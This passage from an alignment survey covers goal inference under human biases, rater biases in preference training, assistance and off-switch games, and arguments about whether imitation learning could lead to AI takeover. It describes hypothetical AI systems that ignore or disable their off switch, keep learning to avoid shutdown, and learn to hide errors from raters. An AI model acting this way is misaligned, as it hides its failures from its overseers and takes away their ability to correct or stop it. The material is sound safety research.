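*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compares a wide range of biases, each of which changes one part of the Bellman equation. This standard planning formula computes an action's value from its immediate reward and the discounted value of what follows. The table lists some of the biases, with examples of what a goal inferrer might conclude if it ignored them.

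| Bias | How the person plans | Possible wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Myopia | Looks only a few steps ahead or discounts too steeply | They don't want the distant goal |
| Illusion of control | Treats likely results as more certain than they are | They don't mind accidents |
| Pessimism | Overestimates the chance of bad results | They don't want what lies beyond a small risk |
| Loss aversion | Gives losses extra weight | The things they might lose are unusually valuable |
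| Duration neglect | Considers only the best moment of an experience | Long, mild pleasures are worth little to them |

Loss aversion shows that even this list contains normative assumptions. Some people may really mind a loss more than they would enjoy an equal gain, and for them the extra weight on losses is part of the goal.

In the main experiment, simulated people moved through 20 randomly generated environments, each with 10 situations and two actions. The goal inferrer was given 64 possible reward functions, including the true one, and calculated the probability of each from up to 30 observed steps. Chan and colleagues scored it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function, so lower scores are better. If all 64 are equally likely at the start, a system that learns nothing scores ln 64, or 4.16.

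When the goal inferrer assumed Boltzmann rationality for people with other biases, it did far worse than with the correct model. It could even do worse than if it had ignored the behavior, because a wrong noise model can produce confident mistakes. For example, a goal inferrer that gives the true reward function a probability of 1 in 1,000 scores 6.9.

In one example, a grid has two rewards, and a myopic person can see only the nearer one and walks toward it. Under the Boltzmann model, they would do this only if the farther reward wasn't much larger, so the goal inferrer concludes that the farther reward isn't much larger. But the person's path contains no information about the farther reward, because they never took it into account.

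Chan and colleagues also found that biased people can be more informative than rational ones. When the goal inferrer knew the correct noise model, it learned more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one in at least one setting of every bias except loss aversion. The snack eater's reversals, for example, reveal that the meal is worth 10 and the snack 4, while the choices of a Boltzmann chooser with no discounting would reveal only that the meal is worth 6 more than the snack.

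In a clearer demonstration, a simulated driver had to merge into traffic, and the goal inferrer had to work out which of four reward functions the driver had. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so watching them reduced the score only from 1.386 to 1.383. Drivers who planned three steps ahead drove worse, but their goals were easier to infer because they overtook by going off the road if they cared enough about speed and otherwise merged normally. Watching them reduced the score to 0.690, which corresponds to a probability of about one half for the true reward function, up from one quarter.

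In many cases, a goal inferrer that assumed the right bias at the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. An inferrer that confused two kinds of myopia, assuming that a person discounted steeply when they planned only a few steps ahead, also did better than the Boltzmann one. But the people in these experiments were all simulated, each with one known bias. Chan and colleagues explain that they couldn't run the same test on real people because there is no independent record of a person's reward function to check the result against.

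### Options the person did not consider

A noise model also includes an assumption about what the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its bright packaging catches their eye. A cheaper packet with more peanuts is on the same shelf, but the shopper doesn't notice it. A system that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that they like bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

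Suppose the cheaper packet is really worth 2 more to the shopper, who notices it on only one visit in five. When they notice it, they buy it 88% of the time, as the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 predicts. Overall, they buy the expensive packet on 82% of visits. A goal inferrer that assumes the shopper always notices both packets will estimate that the expensive one is worth 1.54 more. Data from a thousand more visits would reduce the uncertainty in this estimate without correcting it.

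Freedman and colleagues simulated this problem on four grids containing patches of lava. Each simulated person demonstrated the best route they had considered, and a robot inferred their reward function by comparing that route with the others it believed they had considered. The researchers measured how much reward the robot lost when it was wrong about which routes the person had considered.

When the best route was on both the person's list and the robot's, the average loss was close to zero. When the robot's list contained everything on the person's list and also a better route the person had missed, the average loss was 0.23. The average loss was highest, at 2.06, when the person had missed the best route and each list contained routes that the other lacked. The largest loss in that group was 24.7. The median was zero in every group, so the high average came from a small number of very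 bad cases.

In one of those cases, the person knew only two poor routes and chose the one with slightly less lava. Every other route on the robot's list was shorter and had even less lava, so the chosen route was the worst on the list. The robot inferred that the person wanted to walk a long way through lava, which is the opposite of the truth. Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers lean toward giving the robot a long list, which is more likely to include routes worse than the one the person chose. This makes a complete reversal less likely, but it doesn't help in the shopper's case, where the error arises because the robot's list is too long.

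A single plausible oversight can be enough to distort the inferred goal. In another test, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because people often think of a goal as the place to stop. The robot also considered a route that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere. The person's lava-crossing route therefore misled the robot about their preferences, resulting in a loss of 0.67.

### Noise models fitted to real people

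Recent work tries to make noise models more like human planning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) starts from psychological evidence that people plan only a limited distance ahead, and that this distance changes with the situation. For example, time pressure can shorten it. The method learns one reward function and several policies. Each policy adds up the reward over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate for everything later. The method also estimates which mixture of these policies best describes the person in each situation.

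They tested it on 52 people steering a simulated pedestrian across a road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. The table shows how often each method's most likely action matched what the person did in episodes not used for training.

| | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard inverse reinforcement learning | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Foresight fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
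| Foresight that varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Behavioral cloning | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Varying the foresight clearly improves prediction, but behavioral cloning predicts even better without inferring any reward, as expected, because it trains directly on the person's actions. The case for the new method must therefore rest on the reward it infers, where the evidence is less clear. On average, its rewards correlated with the standard method's at about 0.75 on the crossing task and 0.86 on the highway task. Repeated runs of the new method correlated with each other at about 0.80 and 0.87, so the more realistic noise model changed the inferred reward only slightly more than retraining did. Kim and colleagues don't compare either reward with an independently known one, so we can't tell from the better predictions whether the inferred goals are also more accurate.

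The inferred reward does at least differ from the observed behavior. On the crossing task, it was higher for moving forward than for waiting in all 10 types of situation that Kim and colleagues examined, although people waited more often than they moved forward in six of them. This would make sense if people wanted to get across and stopped because of the traffic.

Kim and colleagues also looked for links between foresight and personality. More anxious people varied their planning depth less on the crossing task, but the correlation was weak (−0.30) and no longer statistically significant after accounting for their game scores.

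### Raters as noisy choosers

Preference training of language models has the same weakness. It usually models noise with the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 applied to two answers. Freedman and colleagues likewise treat a comparison as a choice from a set of two. Any systematic difference between raters' choices and what this formula predicts affects the reward model's scores, and so what the language model learns to aim for.

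Suppose a short answer is better than a long one by 0.5, but raters overrate the long one by 1 because of its length. They then prefer the long answer 62% of the time, and the reward model scores it 0.5 higher. Collecting more comparisons makes that score more precise but not more accurate. Horter and colleagues' method of lowering β for suspect comparisons can reduce this kind of error, but it wouldn't correct a bias that nobody had thought of.

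Raters also judge some qualities more reliably than others. Suppose correct code is worth 2 to them and a friendly tone is worth 1. Checking code is hard, so their effective β for correctness is only 0.25, while for tone it is 1. They prefer correct code to incorrect code 62% of the time, and a friendly answer to an unfriendly one 73% of the time. A reward model fitted with β = 1 for both qualities will assign 0.5 to correctness and 1 to tone. It will score a friendly answer with broken code above a blunt answer with working code, even though the raters want the opposite.

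Differences between raters cause other distortions. Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 2 for 60% of raters and worse by 6 for the other 40%. If we can compare these amounts between people, A is worse by 1.2 on average. Yet the first group chooses A 88% of the time and the second almost never does, so A wins 53% of comparisons and gets a score 0.12 higher than B's. The reward model learns how often people prefer each answer but loses much of the information about how strongly they prefer it.

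In some cases, the inferred goal matches no rater's goal. Suppose three equal groups of raters rank three answers as A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B. If everyone follows their ranking and the developers collect equally many comparisons of each pair, A beats B two times out of three, B beats C equally often, and C beats A equally often. The best-fitting reward model gives all three answers the same score, although every rater has a clear favorite. Training a separate reward model for each person would avoid this, but each model would have much less data.

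The formula also assumes that the raters judged the answers as they really are. Raters may see only part of what happened, especially when an AI agent carries out a long task and they read its final report. Suppose two agents install a program and encounter the same errors. One reports them, while the other hides them and says that everything went well. If the raters knew the facts, they would value the honest result 1 point more. Because they see only the reports, the dishonest result looks 2 points better to them, and they choose it 88% of the time. The reward model then scores hiding errors 2 points higher than reporting them, and training makes the language model more likely to hide them.

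When raters see everything but compare by different standards, as in the study by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, a developer who knows each rater's standard can still infer the same goal from all of them. Hidden errors are harder to correct for. A noise model that accounts for what the raters saw could stop the system from rewarding concealment. But the raters' choices contain no information about how much they would mind errors they never see, so developers have to show them the errors to find out.

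## Whether uncertainty about the goal keeps a goal inferrer correctable

A goal inferrer with a wrong noise model can infer a badly wrong goal, but this matters less if the person can stop the system before it does harm. The best safety argument for goal inference is that a system unsure what the person wants has a reason to ask, wait for the answer, and let the person switch it off.

### Assistance games

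*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out the framework behind this argument, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. A person and an AI system act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the person knows. The system starts with a prior probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the person. Because it receives the person's true reward rather than its own estimate of it, the system does better by learning θ.

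An assistance game differs from ordinary IRL in two ways. The system tries to get coffee for a person who wants it, whereas a system that adopted that person's reward function would try to get coffee for itself. The person can also teach the system, instead of behaving as if nobody were learning from them, as IRL assumes.

In one of the paper's examples, the person makes two items, which can be paperclips, staples or one of each. The system then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. If a paperclip is worth 0.52 and a staple 0.48, a person who ignores the system makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The system learns only that paperclips are worth more than staples, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.04, but the system infers that they are nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The noise model now has to describe how people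 teach as well as how they make mistakes.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues studied a simple assistance game. The system is considering an action, and only the person knows what the action is worth. The system can take the action at once, bypassing the off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the system off.

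Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. A person who never errs allows the action only when it is good, so waiting for them is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfectly rational person is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better if the system thinks the action could be either good or bad.

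If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, they sometimes block a good action and sometimes allow a bad one. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e.

This is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4. If the system estimates e at 0.45, it still assigns the action a 55% chance of being good after the person tries to switch it off, so ignoring them has the higher expected value by its estimate. The noise model therefore determines whether the system defers, as well as what goal it infers. If the person errs only 10% of the time, waiting would have been worth 5, and the person loses 3 because the system's estimate of e was wrong.

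Sometimes a system should not defer to its user. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because its task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of whether the car is doing it.

The more confident the system is that an action is good, the more reliable the person has to be for the system to wait for their decision. If a good action gains 10 and a bad one loses 10, a system that rates the action as probably good waits only if the person's error rate is below the system's own chance of being wrong.

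| System's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a person who never errs | Waiting is better if the person errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40% of the time |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 10% of the time |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% of the time |

Designers could make the system defer by having it assume that the person almost never errs, but it would then give the person's approval too much weight. Under Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, a person with 10 units of utility at stake chooses wrongly about once in 22,000 decisions, so the system treats any proposal the person approves as almost certainly good. If the person actually errs 20% of the time, one approved action in seven is harmful.

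For a system whose beliefs about the action's value U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the advantage of waiting over the best alternative as

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction).

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, and π′(U) is its slope. The first term is large when the system is very unsure and the person's decision depends strongly on the action's value. If the person pressed the switch at random, the slope would be zero and the system could only lose by waiting for the person's decision. A correction is a decision that goes against the system's best guess.

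A system that is much less sure than its evidence warrants is not very useful, although the formula might suggest making it as unsure as possible. In simulations where the system had its own noisy estimate of the action's value, it produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the quality of that estimate. Extra uncertainty gave it a stronger reason to wait but reduced the value it produced, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

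### Private information, repeated decisions and the cost of asking

The off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the system knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that without this assumption, a system can have reason not to defer even to a perfectly rational person.

In their example, an assistant has code for deleting files, which is equally likely to be for the old or the new version of the person's operating system. The person knows which version they have, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. Running the right code has a payoff of 3 on the old version and 5 on the new one. Code for the new version crashes an old computer, for a payoff of -5, and code for the old version fails harmlessly on a new computer, for a payoff of -1.

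If the assistant always asks, the person allows the code only on the new version, and the average value is 1. If it runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code, the average is 1.75. If it always asks and also tells the person which code it has, the average is 2. Garber and colleagues prove that the person can safely make every decision if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed. But limited communication can make the best assistant defer less often than it would with no communication. This is a problem for a system that knows far more than it could explain.

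Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, relax other assumptions. Suppose the system has 100 rounds and two possible actions. It proposes the first, and the person tells it to switch off. The system learns that the first action is bad, but the second might still be good, so it stays on to propose that one. To fix this, Freedman and Gleave let the person answer "wait" as well as "off", so that "off" means that none of the actions is worthwhile.

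Asking also takes the person's time. When e = 0.1, waiting is worth 3 more than acting, so the system should ask only if the time a question takes is worth less than 3. A household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be useless. But if the robot asks about whole plans instead, the person is more likely to misjudge them, which again weakens the robot's reason to defer. Freedman and Gleave point out that when the systems in their examples fail to defer, they mostly pause or act cautiously, and seldom take the action the person rejected.

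### When obedience beats inference

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that always follows orders with one that treats orders as evidence about what the person wants. In each round, the person orders an action, and the inferring robot takes the action that is best under its estimate of the person's reward function.

If the robot's model is correct and the person sometimes gives bad orders, the best possible inferring robot gets more reward on average than the obedient one, but only by sometimes disobeying. As it learns, it disobeys more, until it follows only the best orders. A less rational person has more to gain from such a robot in the end, but their orders are poorer evidence of their goals, so the robot takes longer to learn.

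Some errors in the model are harmless. If the robot chooses the reward function that makes the person's orders most probable, assuming the wrong β rescales its estimate but doesn't change which action looks best. A wrong β can mislead the ideal robot, which also uses a prior, because β determines how much weight the orders get against the prior.

Omitting a feature the person cares about is more serious than including an irrelevant one. In simulations where each action had 10 features, robots that modeled too few of the features the person cared about disobeyed more than they should have and could do worse than an obedient robot. Robots that modeled extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the correct model, but still outperformed the obedient robot.

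To see why a missing feature causes disobedience, suppose a coffee-serving robot assumes that a person likes either bigger cups or smaller ones. No reward function in its model makes medium the single best size, so the robot has no reason to serve a medium when the person orders one. Even if they order it every morning, the robot will attribute the orders to noise.

### A sign error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can remove a system's reason to defer. In the first game, the system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 if θ = 0 or −50 if θ = 1. The two values of θ are equally likely. In 10% of cases, the programmers have made a sign error, and the system assigns the risky action a value of 54 when θ = 1.

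The faulty system takes the risky action regardless of what the person says, because it rates that action above the safe one for either value of θ. The person loses 50 in 5% of games, which averages 2.5 per game, and can gain at most 2 in any game. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the system values continuing at 2 or 54, depending on θ, and switching off at 0. It therefore ignores an instruction to switch off, whatever it believes about θ. The system is unsure about θ, as the argument requires, but the error is in a part of the model that it treats as certain.

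Carey then supposes that the programmers hard-code the system to obey the off switch. The person can now get 0.9 on average by ordering the safe action and switching off any system that disobeys. But if the faulty system can avoid situations where the switch works, it has a strong reason to do so. A large reward for switching off would make a sound system switch itself off too. A reward equal to what the system would otherwise have earned works only if avoiding the switch lowers the system's reward.

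Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism shouldn't depend on the prior, the reward function and the list of actions all being free of serious errors. A small, separate module whose code engineers can verify would be safer, provided the rest of the system has no incentive to remove or avoid it.

### After the system has learned the goal

Even without a programming error, a system has less reason to defer as it learns. *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that a capable system would prefer to learn what it can from people and then act without them. It may also resist being switched off before it has finished learning, because it can predict that it will do better later.

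In the off-switch example, this could happen if the system can disable its switch, study the person's other behavior, and then judge the action with only a 5% chance of error. Doing so is worth 6 − 0.5 = 5.5, while asking a person who errs 10% of the time is worth 5, so the system disables the switch while it is still unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their game, in which the person's decision is the only source of information.

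If the system is that accurate, the person is better off too, so the dispute is about whether it will learn the right goal. Defenders of assistance games can reply that a system with a suitable prior and a correct noise model stops deferring only when it no longer needs to. Critics answer that people want an off switch in case the prior or the noise model is wrong.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the worry with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favorite color. It doesn't know what that color is, so it has a reason to ask. But if every goal it considers possible involves paperclips, it will never learn from asking about colors that people don't want paperclips.

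Making the uncertainty impossible to resolve doesn't keep a goal inferrer correctable. Once the system expects to learn nothing more, it acts on the average of the goals it still considers possible. For example, if it can't tell whether people want paperclips or staples, it can make half of each and get half of the maximum under either goal. It would hand control to people only if it expected them to achieve more than half of the maximum.

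### Broader models, tests and other designs

One reply is to give the system a wider prior. Milli and colleagues' results support this, since their robots with extra features erred toward obedience. Carey objects that reasoning over everything that could matter is computationally intractable, so designers will have to use approximations, which may contain their own errors.

The system can also test whether its model fits. Milli and colleagues' robot obeys the first ten orders. For each one, it works out which reward function that order alone would suggest, and whether it would then have chosen the action ordered. If its choices often differ from the orders, the model is probably missing something, and the robot stays obedient. In simulations, this robot earned more reward than the ordinary inferring robot when features were missing, and did equally well when none were.

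Carey gives an example of a failure that this test cannot detect. Suppose the system records a good action and a bad one as the same action. Whenever the person chooses the good action, the system's prediction appears correct, so it passes the test. Once it starts acting for itself, it chooses the bad action every time. If the good action was switching off, the system will never obey an instruction to switch off.

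Designers could instead keep the system unsure about its noise model. In a comment under *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a co-author favors either this or methods that don't depend on a single model of human behavior, because eliminating every error from such a model seems impossible. But doubt about the person's error rate doesn't by itself make a system more deferential. In the off-switch example, the system's behavior depends only on the average error rate it expects, so a system that thinks e is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.6 behaves like one that is sure e is 0.35.

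The prior could also favor deferring. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that uncertainty is necessary for deference when the person is not fully rational. It leaves open whether designers could use what they know about human preferences to build a prior that favors deferring.

Other designs don't rely on uncertainty about the goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses several reward functions in a strict order of priority, so the system considers its task only after satisfying the safety requirements. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a coding assistant without inferring the user's goal. The assistant writes the predictable parts of the code and leaves the important design decisions to the user.

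The uncertainty argument may also apply to few real systems. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that AI agents treat their goal as settled by default, though it acknowledges rival views.

### Assistance games in practice

For years, researchers had solved only very small assistance games, with about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft. Only the person can see the plan of the house, and there are more than 10^400 possible structures. Both players gain 1 point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose 1 point for each incorrect one.

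Laidlaw and colleagues train a neural network to predict both the goal and the person's next actions. During training, the assistant uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of moves. The training also needs a simulated person, so they compared eight models of human players. The two that built almost optimally predicted real people's actions poorly, and assistants trained with them performed worst. The best assistants were trained with models that combined planning with an imitator of five people, trained on at most 18 recorded games.

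The researchers compared the resulting assistant with an imitation-based one, which first learned to predict a builder's actions and then to copy an expert human assistant. With a simulated builder, the assistance-game assistant built 26% of the house and reduced the builder's actions from 245 to 179. The imitation-based assistant built 3%, and the builder needed 241 actions.

Sixteen people then built the same house alone and with each of three assistants, in random order. They rated each assistant's helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving the assistance-game assistant 3.1, the imitation-based one 1.7 and a human expert 4.0. They liked how the assistance-game assistant learned from corrections. After someone removed one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove others like them.

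This is good evidence that a system can be useful while remaining unsure of the goal, but weaker evidence that goal inference beats imitation. The imitation-based assistant had only a few games from which to learn how the expert played, and a perfect copy of the expert would presumably have earned the same 4.0. The experiment also didn't test whether the goal-inferring assistant would let people switch it off. That assistant trained on houses from the same collection as the test houses, so it never faced a kind of goal that its designers had left out.

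Work published in 2026 has made assistance games easier to solve under particular conditions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* gives a method for computing exact solutions while a robot is running, if the robot can resolve its uncertainty in a single step. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* gives efficient algorithms for a person and an assistant who interact repeatedly. These algorithms approach at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the reward from the best pair of fixed policies. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless fast randomized algorithms can solve every problem in NP.

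*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to language models. The system lists several things the user might want and simulates the user's answer to a possible question under each one. It asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. On a household planning task with simulated users, it satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct an answer afterwards, the system often answered first, which makes sense when mistakes can be undone.

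Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested ordinary reasoning models, which don't explicitly calculate what a question is worth. These models generally asked fewer questions at higher reasoning effort settings.

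## Whether a good copy of a person would be safe

A goal inferrer lets people stop it only while its model of them gives it a reason to allow this. An imitator accepts correction whenever the person it copies would have, without needing such a reason, so its safety depends on how well it copies that person and on what that person would do.

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that a system that imitates a person well is unlikely to cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would then let humanity die out. A system that did both would therefore be "an extremely poor imitation of any human" and easy to tell from one. Supervised learning trains a system to be indistinguishable from the person it imitates, and a more advanced system should come closer to that.

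They conclude that anyone who expects an advanced imitator to cause extinction should explain rigorously how it would happen. They restate six such explanations step by step and look for the faulty step in each. They think AI can threaten humanity, but they see the danger in agents that plan over the long term and are trained to be as competent as possible, and they want regulators to treat imitators differently.

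A system can be a poor imitation without this showing up in training. Suppose a system copies someone perfectly, except that it does something catastrophic in one action out of a million, chosen at random. KL(person‖copy) is then at most about 0.000001 nats, which no engineer would notice in the training loss. Cohen and Hutter's conclusion therefore requires both a low average error and that nothing inside the system chooses when to stop copying. Most of the six accounts describe something that might make that choice.

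### Planning inside a predictor

In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that even an AI built only to answer questions would have goals. He wrote that "the AI needs goals in order to decide how to think", since it must choose which information to gather and which methods to use. Cohen and Hutter apply this to imitation and call it the attention director argument. A very good predictor of human actions needs some part that decides what to pay attention to, with the goal of predicting accurately. Most goals are easier to achieve with control of the world's resources, so the attention director tries to take control of them.

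Their reply concerns what the attention director would believe about the effects of its choices, which it has to model in order to plan. In a simple model, a choice affects only the rest of the current computation, which ends when the prediction comes out. In a more complex model, a choice changes the state of a particular computer on Earth, which might then affect other things. Both models fit everything that has happened so far, because engineers build computers whose intermediate steps don't disturb their surroundings. The simple model is also enough for the task, since nothing that happens after a prediction can make it more accurate. Similarly, a person doing mental arithmetic decides which digit to carry without considering whether their brain activity could move nearby objects.

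A system that predicts people well presumably knows a lot about Earth, perhaps including the computer it runs on. Cohen and Hutter answer that such knowledge covers only what the computer actually does. Planning also requires knowing what would happen under choices the system doesn't make, and connecting those choices to the machine makes the model more complex. They don't estimate by how much, and a system that has read thousands of books about computers may need to add very little. Their reply works best for a system that learns from a fixed record. If the system keeps learning while its actions affect what it must predict next, its choices have visible effects outside the computation.

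Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2023, arguing that an imitator that can simulate a person reasoning about means and ends must contain the ability to reason that way. In the full version of this rational subroutine argument, the part with that ability discovers that controlling people is the best way to achieve its ends.

Cohen and Hutter accept that a good copy would be able to plan, but they distinguish the way people plan, which is "a bit lazy", from planning that would use every available resource. Only the human kind helps to predict people. They add that a planning routine needs a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of what those actions do, and that it produces only a plan. For example, a routine might work out which emails to send and which payments to make in order to manufacture computers, but no factory would start work unless something sent the emails.

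An imitator with a real email account sends the emails it predicts the person would send, so the plan it carries out is a human one. If developers later train the system for something besides imitation, it can still use its planning ability for other purposes.

### Simulated beings with plans of their own

Christiano's 2016 argument concerns a predictor that ignores how much computation its predictions require. It considers every program that could have produced its data and weights each by the universal prior, which favors simpler programs. Some short programs simulate entire universes, in which intelligent beings may evolve. These beings might realize that a predictor somewhere is treating their universe as a possible source of its data. They could then broadcast a signal that matches the record of a person's behavior on Earth. Once the predictor relied on this signal, they could insert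 a deliberate, well-timed error that leads people to build an AI serving the beings' interests. Cohen and Hutter call this the Cartesian demon argument, after the demon that Descartes imagined might be deceiving him.

Their reply compares two explanations of the record. In one, beings evolve, decide to influence predictors, and choose at random from the worlds that are important and easy to exploit. In the other, the program itself chooses at random from those worlds. The second explanation predicts the same record without the beings, so it should be shorter and get more weight. If the longer explanation were better, they add, we should also believe that a demon has been supplying our own experiences.

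Christiano defended the argument in the comments under Cohen's *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* (2021). He argued that a program would have trouble locating the readings of one camera on Earth, whereas the beings can choose signals that are easy to find. They could control the highest-energy events in their universe or build a quadrillion cameras. If they tried this with a probability of only 1%, the penalty would be just 7 bits.

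Cohen objected that the beings have no way to learn how their universe's program produces its output, so being intelligent doesn't help them guess. If the program has 80 output instructions, and each might write 0, write 1 or do nothing, there are 3^80 possibilities, and guessing the right one takes 127 bits. Christiano replied that the beings could ignore the possibilities they can't influence and aim at many of the others at once.

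At one point, Cohen's rough estimates for the steps came to 96 bits with the beings and 30 without them, which would make the beings 2^66 times less likely. He then agreed that a program could save a significant number of bits by searching for signals that look deliberate. The two didn't settle their disagreement, but it may matter little for real systems. Engineers train neural networks by adjusting them step by step, not by weighing every possible universe. According to Cohen and Hutter, Christiano claims only that the argument might apply to the systems people end up building.

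### A character in a story

The character destiny argument comes from a 2022 short story by the writer Gwern Branwen. In it, an imitator of human writing comes to believe that its recent actions belong to the origin story of a superintelligent AI. It predicts how that origin story continues, with the AI taking over and killing everyone. Branwen considers this unlikely but plausible enough to discuss.

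Cohen and Hutter doubt that an imitator would make this mistake unless someone set it up to, since its data do come from people on Earth. Even if it did, it would be imitating a human author, who wouldn't know how to take over the world. The author could write that the AI seized every government, but not the commands that would achieve it, so the story would not cause a takeover even if the document were connected to an internet terminal.

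This works for world domination because nobody knows how to achieve it, but it works less well for crimes that authors understand. A realistic story about a hacker might include a command that deletes a company's files, and an imitator connected to that company's computers would actually delete the files by writing it. The risk is greater for a language model trained on many writers than for a copy of one person who never writes fiction.

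### Powerful planning before human limits

The argument that Cohen and Hutter call simplicity of optimality starts from machine learning's bias toward simple explanations. In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2019) reasoned that a flexible system trained to copy human decisions should learn something close to the planning that produces them. It won't learn exactly the right process, so it may plan for goals that people don't share. For example, a person may plan only a limited time ahead, while the system learns to plan in a similar way but with no time limit.

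Suppose a shopkeeper plans 30 days ahead. A machine that costs 100 and saves 1 a day would lose 70 over that period, so the shopkeeper doesn't buy it, though a planner with no time limit would. Both would make the same decisions about purchases that pay for themselves within 30 days, so you couldn't tell them apart from a record of a thousand such purchases. The planner with no limit is also simpler, because specifying a limit between 1 and 32 days takes 5 bits. A simplicity prior therefore makes the unlimited planner 32 times more likely before any purchases are observed.

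A few informative choices can reverse this. If the unlimited model gave a 1% probability that the shopkeeper would turn the machine down and the limited model gave 99%, one refusal moves the odds to 3 to 1 in favor of the limited model. A second refusal moves them to about 300 to 1. The danger therefore depends on whether the record contains decisions in which the human limits made a difference.

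Cohen and Hutter believe that any realistic record of human behavior rules out the explanation that people act optimally. Optimal behavior would mean first taking over the world to make sure of success, and nobody has ever done that. Even spending hours on the wording of a paper is nothing like it. The optimal explanation might still fit a few contexts where people happened to do the best possible thing, but a model that acts optimally only in those contexts and like a human everywhere else is an awkward explanation of the whole record. If a small change to the system would make it predict people better, an advanced learning algorithm will probably make that change.

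Cohen and Krueger had debated the point online before the paper. Cohen first thought the worry was that a system might plan as people do, but toward slightly wrong goals, and he didn't think that would cause a catastrophe. Krueger explained that he meant superhuman planning, which is probably simpler than human planning. Cohen replied that a predictor would start with one hypothesis for every possible goal, each treating the person as a superhuman planner with that goal. He argued that each hypothesis implies the person will do something like take over the world, so the predictor would discard them all immediately when the person doesn't.

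Krueger called this a very good argument and said he was still deciding how decisive it was. But he was thinking of a neural network, which may learn through sudden insights and memorize whatever those insights don't explain. It might first discover planning in general and only later learn that people plan over short periods, with rules of thumb and restrictions. Until it learned that, it would be a powerful planner without human limits.

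During ordinary supervised training, such a network would have little chance to do harm, because its outputs are only predictions that the training program compares with the record. It would also predict people badly wherever the limits matter, so its error would be high until it learned them. The gap is more worrying if it never fully closes. A network could learn the limits separately for each kind of decision in the record and still lack them for other kinds. The shopkeeper's copy might refuse expensive machines but plan without any time limit if someone put it in charge of a bank.

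Cohen's argument also rules out less than it might seem to. A superhuman planner would leave visible traces in the record, but a person with unlimited ambitions and ordinary abilities would not. Such a person might work in a shop for forty years because nothing better was available, and the record of those years would also fit someone who was content with the job.

In the same discussion, a commenter argued that a copy accurate enough to be safe is harder to build than a dangerous AI, because the copy has to get human values right, while the dangerous AI needs only a rough idea of what people will do to stop it. Cohen thought that taking over the world would require a detailed model of people's strategic thinking, so the two tasks may be about equally hard. He also thought that moderate errors about values would do little harm in an imitator, since modeling a person as completely indifferent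 to human life would be a very large error.

### Deceptive alignment

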